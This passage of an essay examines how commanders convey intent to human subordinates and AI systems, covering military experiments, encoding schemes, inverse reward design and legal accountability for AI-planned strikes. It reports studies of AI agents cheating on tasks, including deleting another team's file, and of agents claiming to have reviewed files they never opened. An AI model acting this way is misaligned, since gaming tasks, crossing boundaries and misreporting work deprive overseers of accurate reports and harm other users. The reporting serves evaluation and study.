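Army officers have the same trouble. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes an experiment that Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army lieutenant colonel, ran with four active battalions: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry. Shattuck also wrote *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000) with David Woods.

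Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back to him. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

An investigator then wrote two reports of surprising events for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their task, although they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said how he expected each company commander to respond, and the company commanders gave their answers separately. The battalion commander then compared their answers with what he had expected. In every case, his statement of intent contained enough information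 to guide the response.

The 16 company commanders made 32 decisions, one for each of two reports. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these, or 53 percent, matched their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In another three, the answer differed substantially from what the battalion commander had said, but he accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. If those six are not counted as matches, the rate falls to 11 out of 32, or 34 percent.

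The lower figure is probably too strict, because an officer who serves his commander's purpose in a way the commander had not thought of has done what mission command requires. The three lucky answers should not count. Removing only those leaves 14 matches out of 32 decisions, or 44 percent.

The sample was also small. Even if all 32 decisions had been independent, which they were not, the 53 percent would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 69 percent. Shattuck tested only moments when the plan no longer applied, which are the moments intent statements are meant for, so his figures don't measure how often officers go wrong in ordinary operations.

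The company commanders had served under their battalion commander for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. This is some evidence against the idea that mission command works because people come to share an outlook, but 16 officers are too few to rule it out.

The successful officers first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. The unsuccessful ones mostly didn't mention the intent. Some clung to their assigned task while events elsewhere put the whole battalion's purpose at risk, and some would not act without more information. One chose to move his unit when there was no time, which would have exposed its flank to attack. In a few cases, the two commanders had different definitions of a term such as "delay".

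The officers who ignored the statement of intent had it in writing and had spent a week planning from it. Kwon's models also had the sender's wish available but often replied as though they didn't. The causes may be quite different, but a clearer statement of the purpose would not necessarily have helped in either case, because the purpose was already available to both.

### Cheating rates and what they measure

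It would be unfair, then, to reject machines for falling short of a standard that officers don't meet. But the available figures for machines don't measure them against that standard. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

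*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, reached 62.8 percent. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent followed the wording of its task, much as the lieutenant would if he guarded the broken ends of his bridge.

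The choice of model matters a great deal, since these rates may differ by a factor of nearly 80 between two machines sold for similar work. But an army could not compare the best machine's 0.8 percent with the 47 percent of decisions that did not match in Shattuck's experiment and conclude that the machine is a far better subordinate than a captain.

Honest mistakes don't count as cheating, so a machine that searched the wrong bank all night, or misunderstood "delay", could still have a perfect score. The officers' failures were nearly all honest mistakes. Shattuck describes poor tactical knowledge, misread reports and rigid habits, and doesn't mention anyone trying to fool whoever would judge the answer.

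The tests also measured different things. Shattuck's officers had to decide what to do when the plan had stopped working, and the person who had given the order judged their decisions. Gray Swan's agents had a task to finish, and the test measured whether they took a dishonest shortcut. Neither study gave people and machines the same problems.

One test might even reward some of what the other penalises. The evacuation vehicle went past a limit that its commander had set. A scorer looking for crossed boundaries might record that as a violation, while Shattuck's battalion commanders might well have called it a match. A machine could achieve a very low cheating rate by never departing from its instructions, but it would then be useless when a fallen bridge required it to depart from them.

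A commander can still learn something about a model's discipline from how often it cheats. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that models that cheat on such tasks are more worrying where the stakes are higher. That is plausible, though a score averaged over ordinary tasks cannot establish it. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found cheating in all its tests of what models can do, so the problem is not confined to one company's scenarios.

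Repeating Shattuck's experiment with machines would give a fairer comparison. A battalion commander would write an order, and both his company commanders and several AI systems would plan from it. The experimenters would then tell each participant that the plan had failed. Before the test, the battalion commander would list the responses he would accept, so that a good but unexpected method didn't count as a failure. He would judge the answers without knowing which came from machines. The experimenters could also run each machine many times and vary the surprises, which would show whether its answers followed the purpose of the order or only the wording. Written answers would still reveal little about how a machine behaves after hours of work on a real task.

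For that, the experimenters would need a record of what each machine did, because its own report might be wrong. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents and compared their final reports with their logs. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. The agents that overstated their work missed planted faults almost twice as often as those that had opened every file. If a machine reports that it has searched the whole riverbank, the captain should check its log before she turns the convoy round.

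## How a commander's intent is put into a form a machine can use

Before a machine can search a riverbank on the captain's behalf, someone has to put her intent into a form it can use. Engineers have tried lists of tasks, artificial languages, numerical weights and plain English. Some have also proposed machines that treat an order as a clue to what the commander wants. The bridge order is a useful test for each method because the bridge comes down at two in the morning and the plan no longer fits the situation.

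### Key tasks as a fallback

The simplest proposal is to load the key tasks from the commander's intent into a drone before launch, so that it can carry them out if it loses contact with its operator. Matthew Corbett, an intelligence officer at the Army Cyber Institute, suggests this in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Most small drones need a person to fly them, and both sides in Ukraine jam the radio link between drone and operator.

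He imagines a ground unit that sends up drones to find enemy weapons from a ranked list. The enemy jams the link, and each drone then goes through these steps:

1. It flies to the areas where planners expect targets, in an order they set beforehand. If the enemy is jamming GPS too, it works out its position from motion sensors and a map that it builds as it flies.
2. Its software checks the camera's pictures for objects on the list.
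3. When it finds one, it calculates the target's grid coordinates from its own estimated position.
4. It flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until the link returns.
5. It sends the coordinates and receives a new task.

The drone doesn't fire at anything, though other units probably will once they have the coordinates. Corbett writes that the necessary technology exists but that no single military drone has all of it.

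He picks key tasks because they are discrete and well defined, which makes them the easiest part of an intent statement to turn into instructions. He would also load the end state as instructions, but he leaves out the purpose. The reconnaissance drone can mostly manage without it, since finding the enemy's weapons is still useful after the link fails. A machine at the captain's bridge would need the purpose. Unable to hold the bridge or guide the convoy over it, the machine would keep the road open even though the road now ended at the water.

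The captain could load a further task for each failure she thought of. Checking the ford if the bridge falls, for example, would save this convoy. But an intent statement is most useful in the failures that nobody thought of. Even Corbett's drone might meet one if it spots a minor target in the first area, because its task list doesn't specify whether to report at once or keep looking for the guns that worry the unit most. A scout who knew why the unit wanted the targets could weigh those two options.

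### Languages built for orders

Conventional software needs unambiguous orders. *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability* describes a language that began as a US Army initiative, with a first standard in 1999. The language sorts military terms under five headings: who, what, when, where and why. In this form, the captain might order the platoon (who) to hold (what) the bridge (where) until dawn (when) so that the convoy can cross (why).

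The fifth heading records the purpose, which Corbett's task list has no place for. This helps only if the software uses the entry. A simulation that stores "so that the convoy can cross" only as a remark will still keep the platoon at the ruins. A planner that connects the entry to the convoy's movements can look for another action to let the trucks cross.

*Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* argues that a data model, meaning a fixed scheme of database fields, cannot express a commander's goals well enough. It proposes a formal grammar instead, based on one that linguists use to describe human languages. A grammar makes it easy to build long expressions out of short ones. For example, a captain could say that a platoon holds a bridge so that a convoy can cross, so that the battalion can keep fighting and treat its wounded. The length of this chain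 of purposes affects how much freedom a subordinate can use. If no truck can cross anywhere, a subordinate who knows the last purpose could still send the medical supplies over by boat.

Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet (2022), in *JSwarm*, instead made their language as small as they could. They based it on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia whose only main verbs correspond to "do", "go" and "come". Programs that steer a swarm of robots often work by attraction and repulsion, so in JSwarm "come" means moving towards something, "go" means moving away from it, and "do" means staying put. Two of its sentences, from an example about a sheepdog, look like this:

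- `Dog1.Do.Herd.Herd1` gives an intent: dog 1 has to herd flock 1.
- `Dog1.Come((x=40,y=40).0.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5` gives a behaviour: dog 1 has 30 seconds from now to reach the point (40, 40), and then spends 20 seconds collecting sheep 5.

Each sentence about behaviour matches one movement rule inside the machine, so an operator who reads the dog's log can tell exactly what it is doing. Abbass and colleagues argue that this also makes the machine easier to certify. If engineers can show that it will not accept an unethical request, and that the translation into movement is correct, they can conclude that it will not behave unethically. This conclusion is too strong, because a request can lead to harm that its wording doesn't show. "Go to (50, 70)" sounds harmless, but following it could cause harm if someone has pitched a tent there.

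JSwarm's intent sentences have no place to state the reason for an order. The captain could write `Platoon1.Do.Hold.Bridge1`, but that is the same order that leaves the lieutenant guarding a ruined bridge. If engineers had given the machine a rule for deliveries, she could write `Platoon1.Do.Deliver.Convoy1`, but she would first have to realize that her goal was delivery.

The machine also has to know what the commander's words cover. In *Onto4MAT*, Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass (2022) use an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. They start from the view that people and AI agents can work as a team only if they share their understanding of what is going on. Their ontology concerns shepherding, but one for river crossings might record that bridges, fords and ferries are all ways across. A planner with orders to get a convoy across would then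 consider the ford, which it would have no reason to do if its orders were to hold the bridge.

A commander who writes an order in a formal language has to settle any ambiguity before she sends it, and if she settles it wrongly, the machine will still carry out the order exactly as written.

### Constraints and weights

Numbers can express how much of one thing a commander would give up for another, which intent statements usually leave out. Annett and Giordano doubt that present systems can interpret intent, and in 2026 they proposed building it into the software as numbers of this kind. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* describes their scheme, SYNTHComm. They object to asking a person for approval only at the end, because by then the software has positioned the forces and ranked the targets. But asking at every step would lose the benefit of the machine's speed.

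In SYNTHComm, a machine's activity has a spectrum, in the way that a sound is a mixture of pitches. The low frequencies are things that rarely change, such as the commander's intent and policy limits. The high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. If *A*(*f*) is the machine's activity at frequency *f*, a weighting function *W*(*f*) strengthens or weakens it to suit the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. If this works like the tone control on an amplifier, the resulting behaviour is

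*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

The comparison is easy to follow but harder to apply. Engineers can measure the pitch of a sound, but Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision to look for a ford. They report no trial, and they define *S*(*f*) as the machine's actual behaviour in one place and as the supervisor's constraints in another. Somebody would also have to sort the captain's order into slow and fast parts before the machine left. If they classed "hold the bridge" as slow, the weights would still protect that instruction after the bridge was gone.

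In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), researchers for the US Army, give more practical examples. They imagine a commander who tells planning software to keep between 800 and 1,000 metres above the mountains, or who raises the weight it gives to capturing an enemy position. The evacuation vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues describe also works within such limits, but its commander tells it the purpose of the mission as well.

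Weights can fail to reflect what the commander meant. Suppose two of the captain's forty trucks carry medical supplies and the rest carry ammunition. She gives a planner one point for each truck on the far bank by dawn. At one ford, 38 trucks can cross in time, but the water is too deep for the two medical trucks. At another, only 30 can cross, including both medical trucks. The planner picks the first ford by 38 points to 30, and the battalion cannot treat its wounded. If she had given ten points for each medical truck, the planner would have picked the second ford by 48 points to 38.

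Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had AI. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, writes that the Pentagon under Robert McNamara judged progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the count to please their superiors. Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of the Viet Cong's determination to fight on. According to a history that Gallitelli cites, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

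### Software that briefs the intent back

Planning software may soon test a wide range of plans in simulated battles, and it will need a score to rank them. Someone currently has to program that score by hand for each new intent. Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, built a tool that works from a statement the commander writes in her own words. The tool analyses the statement's grammar to find the relevant information and shows her its interpretation as a picture. It then converts that interpretation into a measure of effectiveness, a number that a computer can calculate for any plan.

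The picture serves as a back brief. If the captain sees the convoy's arrow stop at the bridge, she can correct the tool before it scores any plans.

Schadd and colleagues devised a numerical test of how well the tool understood an intent, and also showed the results to platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood, and liked being able to check its reading of the intent. Their surprise may reflect low expectations. A more informative test would have officers rank a set of plans and check whether the tool's scores gave the same order, much as Shattuck compared company commanders' decisions with what their battalion commander had expected.

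A picture can also be correct when the scoring is bad. A drawing of trucks on the far bank looks the same whether a medical truck counts for one point or ten. The captain would learn more from two sample plans with their scores beside them, because she would see at once that the plan she disliked had scored higher.

### Orders in plain English

Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (2025) reported on a conference panel at which generals discussed the US Army's newly drafted drone strategy. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division said that it took four soldiers to launch a drone ambush, and that AI would start to help "when your drones can understand commander's intent". His soldiers had built a drone for $740, compared with $2,500 for a commercial one, but they still needed software to fly it and help decide where to drop grenades.

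On the same panel, Major General Clair Gill said that soldiers could already use language models to tell a drone what to do, after which its algorithms carry out the instructions "in a very disciplined fashion". This is less than McIntosh asked for, because a drone can accept a task in English without using the reason behind it.

In a trial at the US Army Research Laboratory, described in *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo plan an attack across a river. The order was to cross from west to east by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective called Lion East. The researchers also gave the model the positions of four bridges, a list of every unit and short extracts from military doctrine. Within seconds it produced a plan with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for each of the 16 friendly units. A command could tell a unit to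 move to a point on the map and fight whatever it met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy.

The researchers ran the plans in an adapted version of the computer game StarCraft II, against 17 enemy units that mostly defended fixed positions. They also tested how well the model responded to comments, using the same two each time. In one, they told it to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. In the other, they told it to assign only the scout unit to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the artillery.

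For each version of the system, the researchers ran five plans ten times each. Even without comments, the version that worked from text alone scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. After comments, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert who steered the units throughout the battle. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier systems did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because each of its units received one command at the start and kept to it, while the expert and the earlier systems could adjust.

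A plan's score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost or each retreat across a bridge. A plan got no points for seizing Lion East, although the order made that the final aim. Friendly and enemy losses also counted equally, so a plan that lost five more units and destroyed five more of the enemy's would get the same score. A commander who cared more about losing her own soldiers than destroying enemy units might have ranked the plans differently.

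Goecks and Waytowich conclude that COA-GPT followed the commander's intent, but it was given hardly any intent in the doctrinal sense. The order gave no reason for the attack, and the comments told the model how to carry it out, which mission command leaves to the subordinate. The trial does show that a language model can turn an English task into workable commands and revise them when someone objects. If a bridge had collapsed during the battle, the units heading for it would have kept their commands until somebody asked for a new plan. The model could have written one in seconds, but units under jamming might never have received it.

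Later systems combine the language model with stricter components. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) filters spoken or written commands for safety and has the model turn them into a behaviour tree, a small program that sets out which actions a robot tries and what it does if one fails. A conventional program then compares the tree with a list of permitted elements. This stops the model from inventing actions that the robots cannot perform, but it doesn't show whether a permitted action serves the commander's purpose.

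*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal way to state the order in which events must happen. The captain could use it to require that no truck enter the river until a scout has reached the far side. The system cut non-experts' planning time from 101 seconds to 48, and people had to interact with the swarm an average of 0.79 times, down from 3.49. But less interaction did not always go with better plans. Experts used the interactive features more than non-experts did, and their plans scored 9.8 against 9.0. They might have planned better anyway, but they also had more chances to catch a misreading.

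The system built around a language model can greatly affect whether drones succeed. Ji, Hu and colleagues report in *An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* that drones succeeded 94 percent of the time with their structured system, about as often as under expert manual control, and 11 percent of the time when a language model commanded them directly. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which divides reconnaissance among several drones, also puts a verifier on board. However, success at a search doesn't show what a swarm would do if it found that the missing person had already walked home.

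### Treating the order as evidence

A machine could also treat the order as evidence of what the commander wants, rather than as the definition of what the commander wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for robots that act on a reward, a rule that gives points for good results. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours dirt paths. The robot later comes across lava, which the reward doesn't mention, and it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

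A robot that uses inverse reward design also considers where Alice tested her reward. There was no lava there, so a reward that forbade lava would have produced the same behaviour. The robot therefore can't infer from the omission whether she minds lava. Likewise, the captain was picturing a standing bridge when she gave the bare order to hold it, so her subordinates can infer little from the order about what she would want if the bridge were gone.

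Suppose that *o* is the order she gave, *r* is one possible reading of what she wants, and *S* is the situation she had in mind. In simplified notation, the machine calculates the probability of each reading as

*P*(*r* | *o*, *S*) ∝ *P*(*r*) × exp(*βV*(*o*, *r*, *S*)) / Σₒ′ exp(*βV*(*o*′, *r*, *S*))

Here *P*(*r*) is how likely the reading seemed before she spoke. *V*(*o*, *r*, *S*) is how good the result would be, judged by that reading, if the machine simply followed the order in the situation she imagined. *β* is how reliably she chooses good orders, and if it is zero, her choice of words carries no information. The sum at the bottom covers all the orders she could have given. The sign ∝ means the machine rescales the results so they add up to 1.

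The sum makes the machine take account of what she could have said but didn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people infer from "some of the apples are red" that not all are, since the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

### One order with two readings

In an example with invented numbers, a captain orders a machine to hold a bridge until dawn but doesn't say why. The bridge has just collapsed, and the machine considers two readings of the order. The captain may want to get a convoy across, or she may want to deny the crossing to the enemy, whose engineers could lay a new span on the old piers. Because the machine has information that trucks are on their way, it starts with a probability of 70 percent for the convoy and 30 percent for denial.

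Suppose the only other order she might have given was to get the convoy across. With the bridge standing, both orders suit the convoy reading equally well, so each has a value of 2. On the denial reading, "hold the bridge" has a value of 2 and "get the convoy across" only 1, since the platoon might leave after the last truck crosses. If *β* is 1, the chance that she would say "hold the bridge" is 50 percent on the convoy reading and about 73 percent on the denial reading. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.35 and 0.22, which rescale to 61 percent for the convoy and 39 percent for denial. Her wording has made the denial reading more likely than it was at the start, but the convoy reading is still the more likely of the two.

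Now it has to act. Let 100 points mean that it fully achieves what she wants:

| What the machine does | Points if she wants the convoy across | Points if she wants to deny the crossing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes everyone to look for a ford | 100 | 0 | 61 |
| Keeps everyone at the bridge | 0 | 100 | 39 |
| Leaves a small guard and sends the rest | 70 | 60 | 66 |
| Asks her and hears back in five minutes | 95 | 95 | 95 |
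| Asks her and hears back in an hour | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the machine doesn't ask, the best average score it can get is 66. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the delay lowers the score by less than 34 points. A five-minute wait loses only 5 points, so it is well worth it, but an hour's wait so close to dawn loses 40, which is more than asking would gain.

Jamming changes the calculation. If *q* is the chance that an answer arrives and *c* is the cost of waiting for it, asking is worthwhile only when

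34*q* > *c*

The five-minute call is worthwhile only if *q* is at least about 15 percent. Once the enemy has cut the link completely, *q* is zero and no wait is worthwhile, so the machine should leave its guard, send out the scouts and report when it can.

A cut link also separates the machine from neighbouring units. McDowell and colleagues tell a story about a major under jamming whose software offers three alternatives to the current plan. The major looks closely at the two most likely to succeed, but the more ambitious one depends on a distant battalion that probably wouldn't think of it on its own. Before choosing, the major asks how to get word to the battalion. The machine at the bridge has a similar problem if another unit plans to shell the ford at four o'clock.

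The machine can most easily ask the captain questions before it leaves. If it estimates a one-in-ten chance of losing the bridge, knowing in advance what she would want in that case adds 3.4 points on average, which probably justifies a minute of her time at dusk. The back brief should therefore cover the most likely way for the plan to fail, as well as the plan itself.

Her answer would help in more than one situation. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that designers write separately for different settings, treating each as evidence of a single aim. Suppose the captain adds that if the bridge falls, the machine should look for a ford. If that order has a value of 2 on the convoy reading and 0 on the denial reading, and an order to stay has those values reversed, the probability of the convoy reading rises from 61 to 92 percent. In Corbett's scheme,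 the same sentence would be one more task, and it would be useless if the ford were too deep. With the 2018 method, the machine can also use the sentence to infer what the ford was for, and so look for boats instead.

### Where the inference can fail

In experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot considered a sample of the rewards that Alice might have meant and chose the route whose worst score across them was highest, rather than the route with the highest average. It reliably avoided the lava in simple simulated landscapes. In the table, this rule also favours leaving a small guard, since the worst result is then 60 points instead of 0.

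This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Its choices also depend on the neutral point the designers choose for comparing rewards. If that point is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is, so a machine at the fallen bridge would remain there. In the researchers' tests, comparing rewards with those from the robot's usual behaviour in training worked better.

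The robot had more trouble when another program first labelled each patch of ground as grass, dirt or target. The program labelled some of the lava as "target", so the robot had less reason to be careful. An army's planner could have the same trouble if its camera software labelled a refugee camp as a vehicle park.

The method also cannot find a reading outside the set it was given. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible aims need not take the same form as the possible orders, so the machine can consider aims that the commander has no way to state. Still, if the captain wanted the site held for engineers coming to rebuild the bridge, a machine with only the convoy and denial readings would become confident in one of two wrong readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume a fairly simple pattern of human error. A commander who always forgets the medical trucks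 makes the same mistake in every order, so more orders from her would not correct it.

They expect follow-up questions to be the main remedy. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure for this in which the system asks the user about the situations where it is most uncertain.

An assistance game extends the idea from a single order to a whole exchange. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described it in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a machine play for the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. Her orders, corrections and objections all give the machine evidence about it. Sharing the reward gives her a reason to act in ways that teach the machine, and gives the machine a reason to ask her questions.

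Uncertainty about the captain's aim also gives the machine a reason to obey when she tells it to stop, because her message suggests that what it is doing is bad by the standard they share. A machine certain of her aim would lose that reason, so overconfidence is dangerous even when the machine's best guess is sensible. In war, the enemy may also send "stop", so the message is evidence of what the captain wants only if it came from her.

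Most of today's AI agents don't do this calculation explicitly. A language model may do something like it when it reads an order, but Kwon's models often inferred what a sender wanted and then ignored it. An engineer who added the formula to the model's instructions would still have to test whether the model acted on the result.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Purpose | Ambiguity | Checking | Loss of contact |
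|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key tasks as a fallback | Dropped | Little, since the tasks are discrete | Easy, by reading the list | Works while the tasks still make sense |
| Formal languages | Kept if there is a "why" and the planner uses it | The commander settles it in advance | Easy for those who know the language | The order adds nothing that she did not write |
| Constraints and weights | Kept as far as the numbers reflect it | Hidden in the numbers | Hard without sample plans and their scores | The machine can replan, but keeps any mistakes in the weights |
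| Written intent with a back brief | Kept if the score reflects it | Visible before planning starts | The picture tests the reading, not the score | Depends on the planner that uses the score |
| Plain English to a language model | Kept if the order states it and the model acts on it | The model may settle it without telling her | Needs a back brief and tests of behaviour | Poor with one fixed command, better if the machine can replan |
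| The order as evidence | Estimated from the order and its setting | Kept as probabilities | She can correct the list of readings | The machine acts on its best estimate or hedges |

An army can combine these methods. The captain could give her order in English, look at a picture of how the software had interpreted it, and answer a question about the bridge falling, while a conventional program enforced the limits that must never be broken. But each translation from one form to another can lose part of her intent. If the machine briefs her back from her own English sentences, it may repeat them perfectly and then act on a score that leaves out the medical trucks. The back brief should therefore come after the last translation and describe what the machine will do with the weights and tasks it has loaded.

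## Who answers for a machine the commander does not understand

However careful a commander is with her order, the machine may still destroy the wrong building and kill people. Someone then has to answer for the deaths, and the obvious person is the commander who sent the machine. She may reply that nobody could have told her which target it would select. Whether that excuses her depends on how much a person must understand about a weapon to be responsible for using it.

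### How much an officer has to understand about a weapon

On one view, a commander does not need to know how a machine works, only how well it performs, how it fails, and when the rules allow her to use it. Few artillery officers could explain the chemistry of a propellant, and the captain of a warship has not read the guidance software in its missiles. Armies have used dogs for centuries without understanding how they think.

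Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aiming point, and the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in every direction. The chance that a shell lands more than *d* metres away is then

*P* = 0.5^((*d*/50)²)

At 100 metres this is about 6 percent, and at 200 metres it is less than one in 60,000. An officer with these figures can decide whether to fire at a target near a hospital. A court can judge her decision afterwards, even though nobody knows why a particular shell went astray. People who want armies to measure AI systems' behaviour instead of searching for their intentions would treat a targeting system much the same way.

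The opposing view starts from the fact that a shell does not interpret orders. Its misses cluster around the aiming point, so a hospital farther from that point is safer. A planner told to spare "the hospital" can hit its aiming point exactly and still have applied the order to the wrong hospital, perhaps one ten kilometres away. Its errors depend on the wording of the order, earlier messages and what its map shows. Testers can measure how often it fails, but only for the kinds of orders and places they test. The planner that wrecked a hospital in 1 percent of tests did so half the time in a city where half the depots stood near hospitals.

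Captains rely on lieutenants to interpret orders without being able to inspect their brains, which is a good reason to doubt that a commander must understand the inner workings of whatever she commands. But she can rely on a lieutenant partly because he answers for his own conduct. He must refuse a plainly unlawful order, and a court can try him for what he does with a lawful one. If a machine replaces him and misreads an order, nobody can be tried for the misreading.

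Besides the failure rate, the commander therefore needs some idea of which orders the machine misreads and what in its surroundings makes this more likely, so that she can tell when to stop relying on it. This is far less than an explanation of the whole network.

### Whose state of mind counts

Most war crimes require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, observes that the law almost always defines crimes in attack decisions by the attacker's conduct. A court therefore cannot decide whether a strike was a crime from the number of dead alone. It also has to ask what the people who ordered the strike knew and wanted.

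The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, ranks four states of mind. They would apply as follows to the officer who approves the strike on the ammunition depot:

| State of mind | The officer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the strike to damage the hospital, as an end or as a means |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that it will damage the hospital, without aiming at this |
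| Recklessness | Is aware of a serious risk that the building is a hospital, and approves the strike without good reason to take that risk |
| Negligence | Never thinks of the risk, though a careful officer would have |

Purpose corresponds to direct intent and knowledge to oblique intent. Knowing that civilians will be harmed does not by itself make an attack on a military target criminal. The law of war permits such harm if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects.

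Suppose the planner recommends the heavy strike because damage to the hospital will draw the fire crews away, but the officer sees only "92 percent". The planner has direct intent by Ward and colleagues' definition, but no court can try it. The officer can be tried, but she neither wanted the damage nor knew it would happen, and the planner's developers had never heard of the depot. Criminal law has no general rule for convicting a person by combining that person's act with a machine's intent.

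Recklessness covers part of this gap. If the officer knew that the planner often worked from old maps or left important facts out of its plans, and she approved the strike without checking, she knowingly took a risk. But lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) questions whether customary law, the law that binds states without a treaty, supports that standard. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) proposes legal responsibility for recklessness as a reform.

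Both works discuss the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. An American general told the Senate that it was a mistake. Officers fired on the hospital without using an AI planner, so it was already difficult to assign guilt for a mistaken strike before AI was involved.

A rule based on recklessness also gives officers a reason to stay ignorant. Because the rule depends on what an officer was aware of, she is less likely to be held responsible if nobody tells her how the planner fails. An army could reduce this incentive by requiring officers to test the planner and read the results. An officer who failed to do so would then have broken a rule, whatever she knew about the hospital.

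Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes that they did not order, but only if someone under their command committed them. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if forces under her effective control commit a crime that she knew or should have known about, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is easier to prove than recklessness, but a machine cannot commit a crime, even if a functionalist would credit it with intentions. A commander who carelessly overlooks an AI planner's tendency to plan attacks on hospitals is therefore probably not guilty of a war crime, though she could be if she carelessly overlooked her soldiers' plan to shell one.

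National military law can cover some of these cases. Joseph Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), points to Article 92 of the American military code, which covers dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that she intended to hit a protected building. Orenstein wants a human, such as a targeting officer or a commander, to remain accountable at the point of approval. That person would be the one who answers, though for a lesser offence than a war crime.

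### Three ways for the law to treat a machine's intent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would assign responsibility without relying on the machine's intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but put people at risk. They identify two ways the law already deals with entities that lack human intentions. It can ascribe an intention to them, or it can hold someone to a standard of behaviour, usually that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin favour standards of behaviour, and they place responsibility on the people and companies that design and use the programs. They argue that someone who replaces a human agent with a program should owe other people no less care than before.

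For an army, this would mean asking whether a careful team of human planners would have recommended the strike. Searle and a functionalist could both accept the test, and it works even when nobody can tell what the planner was aiming at. But it was designed mainly for civil liability, and it is a poor basis for convicting someone of a war crime, which usually requires more than carelessness. Under this test, a planner with an old map and a planner that uses hospitals could also count as equally careless, although the army would have to fix them differently.

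Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think it is a mistake to dismiss machine intent altogether. They argue that courts and legislators use intent to decide which agreements bind people, who deserves blame and who must bear a risk, and that it has never been simply a report of what was in someone's mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man said he had been joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. American statutes recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without anyone reviewing them at the time, and the necessary intent comes from the decision to use the software for that purpose. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, although a corporation has no mind.

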